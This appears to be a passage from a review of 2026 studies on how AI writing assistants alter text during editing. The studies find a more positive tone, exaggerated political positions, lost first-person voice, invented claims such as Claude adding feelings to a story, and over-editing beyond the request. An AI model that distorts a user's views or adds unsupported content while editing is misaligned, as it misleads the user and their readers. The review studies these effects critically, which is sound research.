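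A third comparison used peer reviews for a machine learning conference. For each of about 9,000 papers, the researchers compared a human review with one that detection software attributed to a language model. The average score was 4.13 in the human reviews and 4.43 in the AI ones. The difference is 0.3 points on a scale that goes up to 10, not the full point stated in the abstract. It is consistent with a drift towards praise, but the models wrote these reviews rather than just editing them. Reviewers who let a model write their reviews may also be more lenient.

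### What readers infer about the writer

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked readers whether they noticed a difference, which word counts and embeddings do not show. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions, as a rating, a list of reasons and a full paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned the rating, the list or the paragraph into a new paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their view. Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

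More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved. They gave a total of 2.9 million ratings of 10,008 paragraphs on 29 qualities. The table shows how AI assistance changed some of these ratings. It leaves out cases where the writer preferred their own paragraph.

| Readers' impression | Average change with AI (points on a 100-point scale) |
|---|---|
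| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |

These ratings show a more positive tone. They do not necessarily contradict the word counts from the student essays, because a text can mention more risks and accidents and still sound calm and hopeful.

The two studies differ more on opinions. Heavy users' essays about money were more often neutral, while the political paragraphs seemed more extreme. This is possibly because the chatbots in the political study always received the writer's position, whereas someone writing about money could ask for an essay without stating one. Assistants may make a user's stated opinion more extreme and write a balanced answer when the user states none, but neither study tested this.

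Editing caused less change than writing from notes. Across 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the chatbot had only the writer's rating. When it had the writer's full paragraph, the average change was 6.0 points if it was told to improve the paragraph and 4.8 if it was told to rewrite it. These averages include changes that most writers would want, such as greater clarity.

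Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers said about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. Yet of the writers who preferred the AI version of a paragraph, 52% said one reason was that it expressed their view better than they could.

In a further experiment with about 8,000 readers, the AI paragraphs moved readers' opinions by 1.4 points more than the writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had changed readers' impressions the most, and was not significant where it had changed them the least. The group with the larger advantage may include more writers whose own paragraphs were weak, which would make the AI versions look more persuasive by comparison.

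### Reducing the distortion made the text less popular

On a scale from 0 to 100, writers' average tolerance was 81 for AI making their writing clearer and 35 for AI making their politics seem more extreme. In a second study with 669 writers, messages warning about such effects did not reliably change how often people edited or preferred the AI paragraphs.

Röttger and colleagues then tried to stop the chatbots from exaggerating people's political positions. In a new study with 769 writers, the chatbots worked from each writer's list of reasons, and the exaggeration averaged 7.4 points. With an added 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position, it averaged 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

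A second method used two reward models trained on the readers' ratings. One predicted how extreme an AI paragraph would seem, and the other used the list of reasons to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The chatbot wrote ten candidates, and the system chose the one closest to the writer's predicted position, with a larger penalty for exaggerating than for moderating. This is a form of best-of-n sampling that aims for a target instead of the highest score. The models' predictions were off by about 6 and 9 points on average, similar in size to the original exaggeration, but the method still cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, to 3.4 points.

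Choosing less extreme paragraphs reduced the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph from 58.9% to 48.8%. It also removed about 27% of the gain in confidence, 27% of the gain in clarity and 17% of the gain in apparent knowledge. The gains in confidence and clarity shrank because readers tended to see extreme writers as more confident and clearer.

This trade-off may be real, but the experiment does not establish that. The selection rule ignored clarity and chose from only ten candidates. A larger search that also scored clarity might find paragraphs that are clear and confident without being more extreme than the writer. The experiment also targeted political extremity, so it does not show whether users would accept a less cheerful assistant.

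### Personal stories in a common style

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) tested newer models on a more personal kind of writing. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 first-person stories, which averaged 244 words. One prompt asked them to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another just to rewrite it, and a third to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

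With the first prompt, all three models changed each of the 13 measured style features in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while emotional words rose by 14%. The share of stories containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%. The count of emotional words includes both pleasant and unpleasant words, so it does not measure whether the stories became more positive.

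Asking for a rewrite instead of an improvement made the changes slightly larger, so the word "improve" did not cause them. The prompt to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%. It more than halved the effect on emotional words but did little to prevent the loss of first-person pronouns. The study suggests that such prompts are better at preventing additions than removals.

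Claude sometimes added claims even when prompted to preserve the author's voice. One storyteller had cheered up a stranger online and felt "the purest form of happiness". With this prompt, Claude described someone "genuinely, quietly happy" who did not feel proud or accomplished, though the storyteller had not ruled out feeling proud.

Van Nuenen reports average embedding similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between the originals and the rewrites, compared with 0.22 for random pairs, and takes this as confirmation that the models mainly changed style. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model, MiniLM, in their main figure and concluded that meaning had changed. Neither conclusion is safe, given the limits of embedding similarity. The rewritten stories also contained more abstract nouns and fewer words such as "because", so they may have lost some of the reasons given in the originals.

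Whether AI edits shift texts in a common direction may depend on the request. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) argues that AI editing leaves no consistent mark on style. Its prompts included requests to simplify a text, paraphrase it and make it punchier. Such different requests could push texts in different directions, whereas a broad request to improve or rewrite a text leaves the direction to the model.

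### Whether news can become calmer without losing meaning

One study reports almost no conflict between tone and meaning. In *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control*, Inoshita (2026) asked GPT-4.1 mini to make 800 news items less emotional while preserving every fact, name and number. A classifier estimated how strongly each text expressed six emotions, and the study added the values for anger, fear and surprise to get an intensity score. Neutral one-sentence versions lowered this score by 13.1%, and versions with an extra sentence of background lowered it by 19.3%.

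The correlation between the drop in intensity and embedding similarity was −0.04 for the short versions and −0.05 for the longer ones. Another model classified only 1.9% of the short versions and 3.6% of the longer ones as contradicting the original. Inoshita concludes that intensity and meaning can be controlled independently.

These measures could easily have missed a loss of meaning. The correlation shows only whether the items that became calmer also became less similar to their sources. It could still have been zero if every rewrite had left out one fact, however much calmer the rewrite was. Random errors in either score would also pull the correlation towards zero.

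The contradiction check also could not detect deletions, because it tested only whether the original supported the rewrite, not whether the rewrite supported the original. The check found support for 95.1% of the short versions, which suggests that the model rarely invented anything. For the longer versions the figure was only 27.8%, mainly because the background sentence added information that the original neither supported nor contradicted. No human readers checked the facts or the tone.

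The results by subject suggest that a conflict does exist for some texts. The short version cut the intensity of sports news by 20.6% but did not change the intensity of world news. Words such as "attack" and "explosion" describe what happened, so the model could not soften them without changing the facts. The diner's complaint is more like world news because it contains no sensational language to remove.

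### Which changes people penalise

In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, Microsoft researchers Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained Phi Silica, a small 3.3-billion-parameter model, to reword short texts from presentation slides. They first had people judge sample rewrites. The raters generally accepted synonyms and changes in word order, but strongly penalised small changes of fact, changes in what the writer seemed to intend, and inferences that the source did not support.

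By that standard, E, the gentle version of the soup complaint, would lose marks for adding a guess that the waiter was having a hard day. But the raters were judging paraphrases, and someone who had asked for a kinder message might forgive the guess.

Before training, Phi Silica changed "obligations" to "debts" and "A.A." to "Al-Anon", a different organisation. Training it on 93,000 rewrites by GPT-5-Chat raised its average score for avoiding invented content from 4.27 to 4.76 out of 5, and its score for preserving meaning from 4.75 to 4.92. Its score for novelty fell from 3.59 to 2.92 because the training examples were cautious.

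GPT-5-Chat also graded these results, so the grades cannot reveal mistakes that it shares with the model it helped train. Tadimeti and colleagues adjusted the grading to match human judgements, but such checks can still miss errors. For example, Tadimeti and colleagues praise the vocabulary of a rewrite that changed "Not Interchangeable" to "Incompatible", which means something different. A plug and a socket are compatible but not interchangeable.

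People also disagree about when a rewrite has changed the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked four language researchers to check 282 scientific claims that a model had rewritten after being told to preserve their meaning. The raters judged 81.8% of the rewritten claims consistent with the originals. The figure fell to 74.5% when the prompt also asked for wording that would appeal to reviewers. The raters agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but often disagreed about which claims had changed.

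A rewrite can change the meaning of a text without changing its sentiment. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an editor that turns "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". The new wording is no more positive, but it would be false if the true value were 1.49 percent. A loss of meaning alone is therefore not evidence that a model favours positive wording.

### What might cause the shift

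None of these studies traces a change in tone to a reward for positive sentiment. Commercial assistants go through several kinds of training, and outside researchers usually see only the prompt and the output.

Abdulhai et al. and Röttger et al. both suspect that the cause is training on human preferences, in which people compare a model's answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If raters like answers that sound confident, well informed and upbeat, training will make those qualities more common, even in edits where the user does not want them. The mitigation experiment fits this explanation, since writers liked the AI paragraphs less when they contained less distortion. But it only shows what people prefer in finished text, and doesn't show how the chatbots came to write that way. A preference reward is also broader than a sentiment score, and could favour analytical language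 as well as emotional language, both of which increased in the student essays.

Training data could have a similar effect. Published prose is usually more formal than conversation or online posts, so a model trained on a lot of it may write more formally without any reward for doing so. This would explain the loss of contractions in the personal stories at least as well as human preferences would. It would less obviously explain why political paragraphs became more hopeful. The similarity between models from different companies does not show which explanation is right, because the companies probably use similar texts as well as similar training methods.

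The prompt also affects how much a model changes. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) studied models that repaired faulty computer code and often changed far more than the repair required. It attributes this to the models misunderstanding the task and behaving as if the job were to deliver robust code, and it found that telling them to preserve the original helped. A request to revise an essay may cause the same behaviour. But the prompt is probably not the whole explanation, because asking the chatbots to preserve political positions had little effect, and asking them to keep the author's voice removed only about a third of the change in the personal stories.

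Researchers could test this more directly by giving the same texts and prompts to a model before and after preference training. If only the later version made the texts more hopeful, the training would be the likely cause. They could then score the original and edited texts with the reward model to see whether it rewards a positive tone or another quality that often accompanies one, such as clarity.
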